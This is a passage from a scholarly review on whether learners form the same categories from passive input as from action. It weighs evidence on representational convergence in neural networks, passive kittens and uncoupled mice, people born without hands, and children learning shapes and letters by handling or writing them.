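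Contrastive training also produced cortex-like representations when the images came from cameras on the heads of young children. This is close to a yoked design, because the children's movements selected the images the model learned from. The result suggests that a learner needs neither motor signals nor reward to develop such representations. Changes in the visual cortex of mice that see images without reward suggest the same. The head-camera result does not show how much the children's selection of images contributed.

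In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel and colleagues (2025) varied the images, network size and amount of training while keeping the objective the same. Networks trained on the kinds of scenes people see matched human brain activity better than networks trained on satellite images or images of cells, a difference that must come from the input. Larger networks and longer training also improved the match. But in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) evaluated more than 600 networks and found that the match to neurons levels off as networks grow, while the match to behavior continues to improve.

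Results for language are also mixed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that larger and more capable models tend to match the brain better. But when one of those studies compared trained models with untrained models of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Another found that training on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, gave nearly as good a match as training on billions.

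Most of these studies fit weights to the brain data, as Zhuang and colleagues did. This can hide differences in grouping, because the fit can give large weights to the units that resemble the brain and small weights to the rest. Two networks could predict the same neurons equally well and still have different similarity spaces.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained with different objectives, different data and even different kinds of input are converging on a shared similarity space, which they think reflects the statistics of the events that produce the data. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Images and text are like the shadows, and networks that learn from either should come to represent the same world behind them.

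Their main measure is the mutual nearest-neighbor score. For each item in a test set, they find the ten items closest to it in each network and calculate the share that appears in both lists. They first compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were more alike. They then compared vision networks with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbors for the captions matched a vision network's neighbors for the images.

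That score reached only 0.16 out of 1, so even the best-matched networks shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbors. This is still about 16 times the chance level of 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

They give three arguments for expecting convergence:

- **Many tasks.** Each task rules out some representations, so fewer representations can support many tasks than a few.
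- **Capacity.** If a best representation exists, large networks are more likely than small ones to get close to it.
- **Simplicity bias.** Deep networks favor simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly. This should keep them from arbitrary solutions such as Braun and colleagues' elephants, which the tasks alone would permit.

The hypothesis covers systems with any objectives, but the arguments for it are narrower. Greater capacity leads systems with different objectives to converge only if those objectives have similar best solutions. The argument from many tasks applies only to systems that do many things well, and Huh and colleagues grant that a special-purpose system, such as one that keeps a car in its lane, might rely on shortcuts that other systems do not share. Their mathematical argument covers one family of contrastive learners and assumes that every observation preserves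 all the information about the underlying event.

Their measurements also include less variety than the number of networks suggests. Sixty of the 78 vision networks were small networks that learned by contrastive training, mostly on different sets of images, and another was untrained. None of the systems they measured were acting agents. The vision networks learned from images that people had collected or generated, and the language models learned to predict text. The hypothesis implies that a capable agent with enough tasks should share a predictor's similarity space, but these measurements did not test that. The argument from many tasks probably has little bearing on the simulated rodent, which is specialized for four tasks.

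One of their results suggests that the training objective matters. CLIP, a vision network trained to match images with captions, was more aligned with language models than the other vision networks were. When CLIP received further training to classify photographs, its alignment fell.

### Chance similarity

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), scores from 0 to 1 how closely two networks agree on the similarities between all pairs of items in a test set. When the representations have many dimensions and the test set is small, even unrelated random numbers can score well above 0. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score.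 Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so chance alone raises their highest score.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so they no longer match their images, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, hundreds of times. They set the new zero at the score that about 5 percent of the shuffled comparisons exceed. If two networks score 0.5 and this threshold is 0.4, their corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

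Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbor score barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Every pair was still more alike than chance on both kinds of measure, so the correction mainly reduced the tendency of CKA to rise with ability. They conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them, and they call this a refinement of the original hypothesis. RSA avoids part of the problem because its chance level stays near zero as networks get wider, but picking the best of many layers still inflates its scores.

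This loss may not matter much for categories, because two networks that give each item the same neighbors will mostly form the same groups, even if one spreads the groups farther apart. Huh and colleagues had preferred the nearest-neighbor score for a similar reason, noting that the precise similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues in reply that the convergence is not only local. The researchers linked all the items in each network into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two networks shared. Even after the correction, more capable models shared more links, though the trend flattened as the researchers required shared links to match more closely in length. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports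 that about 88 percent of the shared links connect an item to its nearest neighbor, so the tree mostly repeats the local result.

Shi and colleagues also question the correction, because layers with a high chance level can raise the threshold for a whole network, and this effect grows with model size within a family. In the LLaMA family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared only the middle or last layers, and prepared the data as the original study had, CKA still rose with size after correction. Whether whole similarity spaces converge therefore remains open.

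They also prove, for an idealized finite world, that changing the objective can change the distances between items without changing their order. If one contrastive objective gives a squared distance D between two items, another gives 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a setting of the first objective. With t at 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The two networks would agree perfectly under RSA with a rank correlation, but not under CKA.

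The link between language ability and neighbor agreement also depends on the size of the test set. It weakened when Koepke and colleagues, in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), increased the set from 1,024 image-caption pairs to as many as a million. Ten neighbors are the closest 1 percent of 1,024 items but the closest 0.001 percent of a million, so the larger test depends on much finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues found that agreement stays nearly stable if the number of neighbors grows with the test set, which suggests that networks share coarse groups more than fine ones. A test that finds the same coarse groups in two networks could therefore easily fail to show whether both separate a gap from a patch of dark floor.

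### Similarity before training

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with untrained models that had random weights. The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. These scores were not corrected for chance, but the overlap of nearest neighbors, which chance affects much less, showed the same pattern, at 0.592 for the untrained models and 0.435 for the trained ones.

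Even an untrained network preserves some of the similarities in its input, and networks with similar designs can preserve them in similar ways. Usama and Chang conclude that training moves models apart from this common starting point, and that the remaining similarity reflects shared architecture and data. They regard this as limiting the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. Trained models could be less alike than untrained ones and still become more alike as they become more capable. The match between images and captions is also hard to explain by architecture preserving input similarities, because a photograph of a heron and the word "heron" have little surface similarity for an untrained network to preserve.

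Usama and Chang also divided each model at the first layer whose activity let a simple classifier predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. All these models learned mainly from text, but they still diverged as they turned their input into an answer. Comparing an acting agent with a predictor could therefore give very different results depending on the layers used.

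### What the shared structure could be

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even identical similarity spaces would not settle what two networks represent. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs when a system sees a dog and also when it sees a horse in poor light. We cannot tell from this correlation whether the pattern represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents "dogs, or horses in poor light" and is always right. Similarly, a frog's convexity detectors might represent flies or small dark objects, and finding the same detectors in another frog would not show which. Landau and Keren look to theories on which what a pattern represents depends on what the rest of the system uses it for. They accept that networks may develop similar useful structures, but argue that this does not show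 convergence on reality itself.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations cannot converge on a statistical model of reality, because such a model is not a representation. This objection seems less serious, because the mathematical argument of Huh and colleagues concerns a table of similarities between events, which a network's own similarities can match. Landau and Keren's argument is harder to answer, but it concerns what the patterns are about, and two learners can treat the same things as alike whether or not we can settle that question.

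*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes a shared structure much like Rosch's. In its model, a network represents each thing as a weighted sum of its attributes, plus noise. The similarity between two things is roughly the sum of the products of their weights on each shared attribute. The attributes are the same for every network, but each network's weights depend on its data, architecture and objective. Bangachev and colleagues extracted attribute-like features from various networks and found that these were often more alike across networks than the full representations were.

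This model explains how networks can have the same neighbors but different distances, but the proof assumes that every attribute has at least a minimum weight in every network. That may be roughly true of networks that have to predict everything in an image. It would not be true of von Uexküll's tick, for which a mammal's shape and color have no weight.

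## Animals and people who see but cannot act

If categories follow the statistics of sensory input, a learner that sees everything another learner sees should form the same categories even if it never acts. Researchers have come close to creating this situation with animals, and some people are born unable to perform actions they see others perform every day. These cases mainly test whether categories depend on the signals that accompany movement, such as the efference copy.

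### The kitten carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein's 1963 experiment with ten pairs of kittens is the best-known use of a yoked control. In each pair, the active kitten wore a harness and walked around a post inside a striped cylinder. A bar passed its movements to a gondola on the other side of the post, where the passive kitten rode. When the active kitten walked or turned, the passive kitten moved with it, so both saw the stripes move past in much the same way. The passive kitten could move its head and legs, but stepping did not move it around the cylinder. The pairs spent three hours a day in the carousel and otherwise lived in the dark, so they could not learn to connect sight with walking anywhere else.

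Held and Hein then gave the kittens three tests. The first two checked whether a kitten, like a normal one, stretched out its paws before touching a table it was being lowered toward and blinked when an object rushed at its face. The third was the visual cliff, a bridge over glass with a shallow drop beneath the glass on one side and a deep drop on the other. The active kittens passed all three tests, stepping down to the shallow side of the cliff 12 times out of 12. The passive kittens failed to stretch out their paws or blink, and they chose the shallow side about 6 times out of 12, as expected by chance. After 48 hours of moving freely in a lighted room, the passive kittens behaved normally.

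These tests measured visually guided behavior, not categories. A passive kitten might have been unable to see that one side was deeper, or it might have seen the difference without being able to use it to guide its paws. To separate these possibilities, the experimenters could have trained the kittens to choose between deep and shallow scenes for food, without having to step down. The kittens' recovery within two days fits the second possibility somewhat better, although a young visual system can also change a good deal in that time.

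*The role of visuomotor coupling in the development of sensory processing* (Wang, 2017), a thesis on the same question in mice, summarizes later experiments by Hein and Held that showed how specific the problem was. Kittens that had never seen their own limbs still stretched out their paws toward a surface, but aimed badly. In another experiment, kittens saw with one eye while they walked and with the other while someone moved them. They later placed their paws correctly only when using the first eye.

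The same kitten passed with one eye and failed with the other, so weak legs or a general reluctance to move cannot explain the failure. The kitten also seems unlikely to have lacked any concept of a surface to land on. It seems to have learned separate connections between each eye's signals and each kind of movement, which looks more like learning to use what it saw than learning to categorize it.

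### Attention and the passive kittens

Other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel result, and the psychologist Richard Walk suspected that passive kittens paid less attention to their surroundings. In 1988 he and his colleagues let some kittens watch toy cars race around a track. Other kittens could drive a go-cart by lifting their heads, which closed a switch. The kittens with something to hold their attention distinguished the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side, but kittens that had similar exposure to light and nothing to interest them did not.

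The go-cart kittens were acting in a sense, because lifting their heads changed what they saw. The kittens that watched toy cars had no such control, so their success is the more serious problem for Held and Hein's conclusion. It suggests that a kitten can learn to respond to depth without walking, as long as it is looking. However, aiming a paw requires more precision than avoiding a drop, and Walk's result does not show that a kitten can learn it by watching alone.

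Held's experiments with adults had a similar history. He and his colleagues gave people prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. People who walked around while wearing the prisms learned to correct for the shift, while people who were pushed in a wheelchair did not. People who drove the wheelchair themselves also failed to adapt, so causing the motion was not enough. But several other laboratories found that passive participants adapted too, and some found adaptation without any movement. The psychologist Irving Rock concluded in 1966 that moving matters only because it lets a person pick up certain information. If he was right, action affects learning in these experiments only by changing the sensory input.

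### Mice whose running did not move the scene

Held and Hein could observe only behavior, but *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex* (Attinger, 2018) describes a mouse version of their carousel that also let researchers record from the visual cortex. Alexander Attinger, Bo Wang and Georg Keller first published the experiment in 2017.

The mice lived in the dark from birth. Starting at 32 days old, they had six two-hour sessions in a virtual corridor over 12 days. Each mouse ran on a ball with its head held still, while a screen around it showed vertical stripes. The mice trained in pairs, and one mouse's running moved the stripes on both screens. Both mice therefore saw the same motion, but it matched only one mouse's running. The other mouse could run as it liked and ran about as much as its partner.

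The researchers then recorded individual neurons in the primary visual cortex, using a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. This time every mouse's own running moved the stripes, and the researchers stopped the stripes for one second at random moments. Later they replayed the same sequence, including the halts, and analyzed the halts during which the mouse was standing still. The images were the same in both cases, so a learner with access only to the images could not have told the two cases apart.

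| Measurement | Mice trained with coupled motion | Mice trained with uncoupled motion |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that responded to a halt during running | 865 of 2,259 (38.3%) | 425 of 2,104 (20.2%) |
| Average response to the same halt while standing still | Almost none | About as large as during running |
| Average response to the start of running | Similar in both groups | Similar in both groups |
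| Average response when the stripes began to move | Similar in both groups | Similar in both groups |

The visual cortex of the coupled mice responded differently when the scene halted during running than when it halted while the mouse stood still. In the uncoupled mice, the two responses were much more alike. The two groups had seen the same things but grouped these events differently. Motor signals should produce this kind of difference, since it separates an unexpected result of the mouse's own running from an identical change in the scene while the mouse is still.

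Attinger and his colleagues explain the response as a subtraction, much as von Holst and Mittelstaedt did for the fly. Suppose a neuron's activity rises with running speed and falls with the speed of the stripes:

activity = running speed − speed of the stripes

If a mouse runs at 20 centimeters per second and the stripes move at the same speed, the difference between the two speeds is zero. When the stripes stop, the difference jumps to 20. If the mouse is standing still when they stop, both speeds are zero and the neuron does not respond. In the coupled mice, neurons that became more active with running did tend to become less active as the stripes moved faster. In the uncoupled mice, such neurons tended to become more active with visual motion too, so the two signals did not cancel.

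A more detailed version of this model explained only about 6 percent of the variation in the neurons' activity on average, although that was at least twice as much as either running or visual motion explained alone. Direct intervention provided better support. The model requires inhibitory cells that respond to visual motion and suppress the other neurons. When the researchers activated a class of inhibitory cells with this property, the response to halts disappeared, and it grew when they silenced the same cells.

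Earlier work found that the neurons' response grows in proportion to the gap between running speed and visual speed. Attinger also considers a simpler explanation, that the neurons respond weakly to any halt and running amplifies the response, but amplification alone would not explain this proportionality.

The uncoupled mice still had motor signals, since their visual cortex responded normally when they started to run. But running did not predict visual motion in the corridor where they trained, so a visual cortex that made little use of running had learned correctly. If we count motor commands as one more input to visual cortex, the experiment even fits the view that input statistics determine categories. As with the color-changing worlds of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, a record of the actions could be enough to learn the distinction.

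The same point applies to the kittens. In a later experiment, Hein and his colleagues found that kittens that had first ridden passively needed more hours of active movement to learn to stretch out their paws than kittens that had always walked. The passive kittens may have learned in the gondola that what they saw had nothing to do with their own steps, and then had to unlearn it. Some of a yoked animal's deficits may therefore come from what yoking taught it, and not only from having less experience.

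The effect in mice was also reversible. The researchers moved both groups to ordinary cages with normal light and kept recording. Within about eight days of the first recording, the groups had come to respond similarly to halts, partly because the coupled mice responded less. The researchers suggest that training in the corridor had given forward running too large a role. Separate groups of coupled and uncoupled mice both learned to navigate a virtual environment in six one-hour sessions and to report halts in three to five.

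The experiment shows that the relationship between movement and sight can change which stimuli the visual cortex responds to similarly. But the mice saw only stripes during training, so we don't know whether this relationship would also change how they group objects.

### Hands and tools in the visual cortex

Research on people born without hands comes closer to everyday categories. Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2017), in *Sensorimotor-independent development of hands and tools selectivity in the visual cortex*, studied a part of visual cortex that responds strongly to pictures of both hands and tools. Appearance doesn't easily explain this grouping, because a hand looks more like a foot than like a hammer. According to Harvard Gazette's *How the brain handles tools* (2017), the area is well connected to the brain network that controls tool use, so it could be grouping hands and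 tools by their role in action.

If people acquire this response by using tools with their own hands, people born without hands should lack it. The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure brain activity in five such people as they viewed pictures of hands, feet, tools and large objects that people do not pick up, such as tables and refrigerators. Four of the five showed the typical overlap between responses to hands and tools.

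The participants had no arms or severely shortened ones. Vannuscorps, Wurm and colleagues scanned the same people and report in *Large-scale organization of the hand action observation network* that none of them had ever felt a phantom hand. Some people born without a limb do feel one, and those sensations might have substituted for experience with a real hand.

Five participants are too few to show that using one's hands makes no difference to this area. Four of the five had the overlap, so the true share among people born without hands could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 percent to nearly all. But a few clear cases do show that a person can develop the overlap without ever using a tool by hand.

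### Feet, other people's hands and inherited wiring

Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette that experience seems to play a rather minor role compared with the organization evolution provided. Striem-Amit went further in Medical Xpress' *Getting a handle on brain organization* (2017), suggesting that the overlap may develop without any experience. The scans do not establish this, because the participants had plenty of experience with tools.

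The five participants all used their feet for everyday tasks, from playing musical instruments to operating a smartphone. If a category depends on what a person does with an object rather than which limb they use, using tools with their feet might have been enough to form it. Two of the five also showed an overlap between feet and tools, which would fit this explanation, but so did one person in the comparison group. Striem-Amit said that the researchers could not draw firm conclusions from so few cases.

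The participants had also watched other people use tools by hand all their lives. Hands and tools often appear together, so the view that input statistics fix categories predicts the same overlap.

The visual cortex of people blind from birth, like that of people born without hands, has the usual specialization for hands and tools. Blind people cannot have acquired it by watching, but they do handle tools, and people born without hands see others handle them. Since each group has at least one of these kinds of experience, either kind could be enough. Striem-Amit has suggested studying the relatives of people born without hands. These relatives have watched someone use tools with their feet but have not done so themselves.

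If the wiring is inherited, the overlap would count against the idea that individuals must act to form this category, but behavior could still explain why the category exists, as in O'Connor's evolutionary game. But inheritance cannot explain every specialized area of visual cortex. Vannuscorps and colleagues note that the area specialized for letters develops only in people who learn to read. Writing is too recent for evolution to have produced an area for it, so experience must be able to create new specializations.

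Overlap on a brain scan also does not show that the brain puts two things in the same category. Each point in an fMRI image averages over many neurons, so an area that responds to both hands and tools could still encode them quite differently.

### Grouping actions by what they achieve

Vannuscorps and colleagues tested grouping more directly with videos of people opening and closing doors and trash bins, using either a hand or a foot. They trained a classifier to tell from a participant's brain activity whether a bin was opening or closing, then tested it on activity recorded while participants watched doors. The classifier can succeed only if the brain encodes opening a bin and opening a door in similar ways, even though the objects and movements differ. For hand actions, it succeeded in much the same brain areas in people born without hands as in the comparison group. The hand actions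 involved grips that a foot cannot perform, so participants born without hands could not have learned this grouping by making the same movements themselves. But they did open doors with their feet, so they had experience of achieving the same result.

Moon, Martinez-Addiego and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding tool actions regardless of the observed acting body part*, extended this approach to tools. Seven people born without hands and 18 comparison participants watched simple and complex tool use, performed by hand or by foot. In both groups, several brain areas distinguished simple from complex tool use, and the distinction carried over between hand and foot. One was in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, the part of the visual system where responses to hands and tools overlap. Moon and colleagues conclude that understanding such actions does not require motor experience, but their evidence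 supports only the narrower conclusion that it does not require experience with hands.

Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Constructs Human Tool-Using Abilities* describes a related 2025 study from the same laboratory, in which people born without hands used tools with their feet in the scanner and comparison participants used their hands or their feet. In both groups, higher-level motor areas encoded the type of action regardless of the body part that performed it, while the primary motor and touch areas encoded the particular body part. An earlier study of reaching and grasping, *Evidence for an effector-independent action system from people born without hands*, found a similar division.

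These results suggest that parts of the brain group actions by what they accomplish, much as von Uexküll's dog grouped chairs with boxes and footstools. The participants born without hands had used tools with their feet for most of their lives, so the results do not show that such grouping develops without action.

The brain's maps of the body depend more clearly on the body a person has. *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation* found that people born with one hand have a diminished representation of the missing hand in the brain areas for movement and touch. Smithsonian Magazine describes two men born without arms who paint with their feet. In most people's brains, a single region represents the whole foot, but each of these men has a separate area for every toe.

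The painters' maps are good evidence that a lifetime of skilled use can create finer distinctions, but weaker evidence that action does so apart from sensory input. Holding a brush between two toes puts pressure on those toes and not on the others, whereas toes inside a shoe are mostly touched in the same way at the same time. A system that learned only from patterns of touch could therefore also learn to separate the painters' toes.

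### What people without hands understand about hand actions

In their review, *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, Ostarek and Bottini (2021) show that the behavioral evidence on congenital motor deficits is mixed. In one common task, people see a picture of a rotated hand and decide whether it is a left or right hand. They are slower when the position would be awkward for their own hand, which suggests that they solve the task by imagining the movement. Some people who have been unable to move one side of their body since birth do not show this effect, but several studies have found it in people born without arms. Awkward hand positions may also be harder to recognize because people rarely see them.

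People born without hands also understand other people's hand actions normally, and like other people, they look ahead to where a moving hand is going. Most of the studies found that they remember these actions normally too, though one found weaker short-term memory for them. Such a deficit would suggest that being able to imagine making a movement helps people keep it in mind, even if they don't need that ability to recognize it.

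Ostarek and Bottini conclude that people do not strictly need to simulate a movement with their own motor system to understand it. They also argue that these studies cannot show that experience is unnecessary, because a person who lacks one kind of experience with an action can often rely on another. They recommend studying things that people can experience through only one sense, such as color. People blind from birth have been found to know less than sighted people about the typical colors of animals, which they can learn only from what others say. A comparable test of action would need a distinction that people can learn only by acting. The connection between hands and tools does not qualify, because people can learn it by watching others work.

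## Whether handling and drawing change how children categorize

Experimenters can use objects and symbols that are new to everyone and decide who handles them and who only looks. Studies of people born without hands cannot control what those people have already seen. Experimenters can also measure categories directly by asking participants which new items belong with the old ones, whereas the kitten carousel tested visually guided movement.

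### Two-year-olds and the wug

In *Action Alters Shape Categories*, Linda Smith (2005) showed 120 two-year-olds a white Styrofoam object, 6 centimeters wide and tall, and called it a "wug". She chose two-year-olds because children that age are still learning which aspects of shape matter. In her earlier work, two-year-olds who knew many object names recognized simplified models made of three or four blocks, while those who knew few names did not.

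A board painted with grass along the bottom and a tree on one side stood behind the wug. An adult moved the wug along the grass or along the tree. Some children then moved it back and forth on the same path three times, while others watched the adult do so. For another group, the adult only put the wug on the table and named it.

The adult then took the wug away and tested what else the children would call by its name. Half of the children chose between two new objects, a taller version of the wug and a wider one. Those who had moved the wug sideways tended to choose the wider object, and those who had moved it up and down tended to choose the taller one. The children who had only watched chose at chance as a group. Many of them consistently preferred tall objects or wide ones, but their preference was unrelated to the direction in which they had seen the wug move.

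A forced choice shows which object a child thinks is the better wug, but not whether the child would call either one a wug. Smith therefore showed the other half of the children one object at a time and asked whether it was a wug. Children who had moved the wug accepted objects stretched in the direction of the movement more often than objects stretched the other way. The difference was largest for objects moderately different from the wug, which are likely to be near the edge of the category. As in the forced-choice task, watching had no effect.

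Smith repeated the experiment with another 120 children and an object that had a taller bump at one end than at the other. Some children held the smaller bump in one hand and pushed the object back and forth. Others held a bump in each hand and rotated the object. The children who used two hands later favored more symmetrical objects, but those who used one hand did not, and they accepted lopsided objects more often when judging objects one at a time. Children who had only watched preferred symmetrical objects whatever they had seen, so the one-handed action seems to have overcome a preference that children of this age already have.

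Each condition had only 12 children for each version of the test, but Smith's statistics for the forced choice in the first experiment imply that the gap between sideways and up-and-down movers was about three times the typical spread within each group. Small samples often exaggerate an effect, but they rarely produce one this large by chance. A more important limitation is that the test began immediately and the adult repeated the movement halfway through. Smith suggests that we would represent the shapes of chairs differently if we used them to tame lions instead of sitting on them. That would require an effect that lasts or builds up over many repetitions, and she tested neither.

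The children received no feedback during the test, so rewards and corrections cannot explain the difference between movers and watchers. But the two groups also had different sensory input. The movers saw the wug in their own hand instead of an adult's, and they felt its surface and their arm moving. To separate the motor command from these sensations, an adult could hold a child's relaxed hand around the wug and guide it along the path. If guided children also favored the stretched objects, these sensations would be enough to produce the preference without a motor command.

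Smith offers four possible explanations:

- Children may have learned that people usually move long things lengthwise, so that they connect the feel of a sideways movement with a wide shape.
- The path of the arm may feel similar to the way a stretched object looks.
- The motor system may act directly on the brain areas that process shape.
- The object's moving edges may blur, which would make it look longer in the direction it travels.

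Blurring should also have affected the children who only watched, but Smith suggests that children may look more closely at an object when they move it themselves. This is worth taking seriously because Walk's kittens learned about depth without walking if something held their attention, and because adults tend to see an object's long axis as parallel to its path even when they only watch it move.

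### Messy handwriting

Handwriting raises the same question, because a child who writes a letter both moves and produces something to look at. In 2005 Marieke Longcamp and her colleagues reported that children aged three to five recognized letters better after three weeks of copying them by hand than after typing them. Writing may leave a motor memory of each letter that later helps the child recognize it. Li and James (2016), in *Handwriting Generates Variable Visual Output to Facilitate Symbol Learning*, proposed instead that handwriting helps because young children write badly, so each time they copy a letter they see a different version of it under the same name.

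Li and James taught four Greek letters to 72 five-year-olds, with 12 children in each of six groups. Every child heard the letters' names and saw or produced four examples of each. The groups differed in whether the children wrote and in how much the examples varied:

| | Varied examples | Nearly uniform examples |
|---|---|---|
| Child writes | Copying letters freely; tracing other children's handwriting | Tracing typed letters |
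| Child only looks | Four typed fonts; other children's handwriting | One typed font in four sizes |

The children then sorted 64 new cards, half typed in new fonts and half written by other children. They put each card in a pile for one of the four letters or in a pile for cards that did not belong. On average they sorted 84.5 percent of the typed cards and 65.5 percent of the handwritten ones correctly. Children who had traced typed letters did worse than each of the four groups with varied examples, and no better than children who had only looked at one font. Those who had only looked at varied examples did about as well as those who had written them.

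Most mistakes came from rejecting cards that belonged. Children wrongly put 29.2 percent of the handwritten cards in the pile for cards that did not belong, but only 5.3 percent in the pile for another letter. The groups with uniform examples wrongly rejected the most cards, so they seem to have learned narrower categories without confusing the letters with each other.

The benefit of tracing depended on how much the marks on the paper varied. If the motor command itself had broadened the children's categories, tracing should have helped no matter what the child traced. Li and James scored how far each mark strayed from its model, and free copies averaged 7.1, compared with 2.1 for traced type. Action therefore helped by producing varied input, and a child who got such input from elsewhere could do without the action. The group that looked at handwriting was close to a yoked control, because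 its cards came from other children in the study.

A network trained only on images should then form equally broad letter categories if the images include enough messy letters. Li and James note that computer models and a humanoid robot have also benefited from varied training. But most letters that adults show young children are neat and uniform, so children's own writing could be an important source of variety.

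The evidence for children who only looked is weaker than this account suggests. The single-font group did significantly worse than only one other group, the children who traced handwriting. The sorting test was also flawed because the experimenter laid out each child's training examples on the table during the test, so a child with four different versions of a letter had more to compare a new card with. The results may partly reflect what was on the table as well as what the child had learned.

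### Conflicting results with children

Seyll and Content (2022), in *Letter-Like Shape Recognition in Preschool Children*, looked for the same benefit and did not find it. They taught eight invented symbols, each made of three lines or curves, to children aged five and six. Twenty children copied the symbols by hand, 22 found and pressed the matching key on a touchscreen keyboard, and 19 assembled each symbol from its parts like a jigsaw puzzle. Only the children who copied by hand produced varied examples.

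A week after training, the children sorted 32 handwritten versions of four of the symbols. The handwriting group sorted 73.3 percent correctly, the assembly group 71.1 percent and the typing group 68.2 percent. These differences were not significant, and in a Bayesian analysis the results were about five times as likely if the training method made no difference as if it did.

The methods did differ on a recognition test, in which children had to pick the trained symbol out of four similar ones. The handwriting group was right 76.1 percent of the time, the assembly group 78 percent, and the typing group 60 percent. When children were wrong, they usually chose the symbol's mirror image. *From Hand to Eye With the Devil In-Between* explains that mirror images are difficult because the visual system normally treats them as alike, since an animal seen from the left is the same animal seen from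 the right. A reader, however, has to put b and d in different categories.

Assembling a symbol requires no pen strokes and produces no variety, yet it helped as much as writing. Seyll and Content conclude that both methods help because they make children examine the parts of a symbol closely. If so, the actions help by directing what the child looks at, which is again an effect on sensory input. But every child in this experiment acted on the symbols, so the results do not show what a child would have learned by looking alone.

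Ibaibarriaga, Acha and Perea (2025), in *The impact of handwriting and typing practice*, found much larger advantages for handwriting. They taught 50 Spanish-speaking children, none of whom could read yet, nine letters from the Georgian and Armenian alphabets, each with its own sound, and then 16 made-up words. Thirteen children copied by hand, 13 traced a uniform model, 12 typed with two fonts and 12 typed with one.

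| Test | Handwriting groups | Typing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Say a letter's sound | 92.3% | 75.5% |
| Write a letter after hearing its sound | 64.5% | 27.7% |
| Pick a trained letter out of four shapes | 90–93% | 90–93% |
| Read a trained word aloud | 71.9% | 37.9% |
| Write a trained word after hearing it | 69.2% | 7.8% |
| Choose between a trained word and a similar one | 61.6% | 47.8% |

Varied fonts helped the typists only slightly. They named 76.8 percent of the letters correctly with two fonts and 74.1 percent with one. Children who traced a uniform model did better than either typing group, naming about 85 percent, and variety alone does not easily explain this advantage. But children who copied freely named 99.1 percent, clearly more than those who traced, so variety may still help children who write. Two fonts are also a weaker test of variety than the four that Li and James used.

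These results bear more on reading and writing than on categories. In the test closest to categorization, children picked out a trained letter, which half of the time appeared in a font that imitated handwriting. All groups scored about equally, and so high that the test could hardly have revealed a difference. The groups differed most when children had to write by hand, which the typists had not practiced. The typists also did no better than guessing when they chose between a trained word and a similar one. Searching an unfamiliar keyboard may have left them little attention for the words.

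### Adults who learn letters and shapes

Robert Wiley and Brenda Rapp compared handwriting, typing and visual study in 42 adults learning the Arabic alphabet. All participants first watched videos of each letter being formed and heard its name and sound, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Handwriting Beats Typing and Watching Videos for Learning to Read*. Wiley and Rapp's 2021 paper, *The Effects of Handwriting Experience on Literacy Learning*, reports that the handwriting group learned faster and did better on tasks they had not practiced.

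The advantage in speed may be modest. *How Learning Experience Shapes the Cognitive and Neural Representations of Letters* (Wiley, 2018) describes a study with the same three methods and the same number of adults. The writers needed an average of 3.67 sessions to reach the required level, the typists 3.92 and the visual group 4.25, but the differences were not significant. By the end, all three groups recognized at least 95 percent of the letters.

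The more important finding for categories is about which letters the learners represented as alike. Two letters can be similar because they share visual features, because the hand makes similar strokes to write them, or because they are forms of the same letter, like A and a. Arabic letters also change shape depending on their position in a word. Wiley had people judge whether two letter shapes were the same or different. People usually take longer to tell apart things they represent as similar, so the response times can show which kinds of similarity matter to a learner.

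Wiley and Rapp report that only the writers learned both the movements for the letters and their abstract identities, which are representations that do not depend on how a letter looks, sounds or feels to write. A motor memory alone would not group two forms of a letter that require different strokes. Wiley suggests that writing strengthens the connections between a letter's appearance, sound and movements, and that the abstract identity links them. In a later talk, *Sensorimotor Foundations of Literacy*, Wiley (2025) still argued that what people learn through handwriting improves their recognition, naming and reading of letters.

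Wiley's study is the strongest evidence among the letter studies that writing adds something beyond the sight of the letters it produces. All groups saw several fonts and the order of the strokes, so neither can easily explain the writers' advantage. All groups also heard the letters' names, which are enough in principle to show that two forms are the same letter. But the writers produced their own versions of the letters, which the other groups did not see, and only 12 people in each group completed the training and the later tests.

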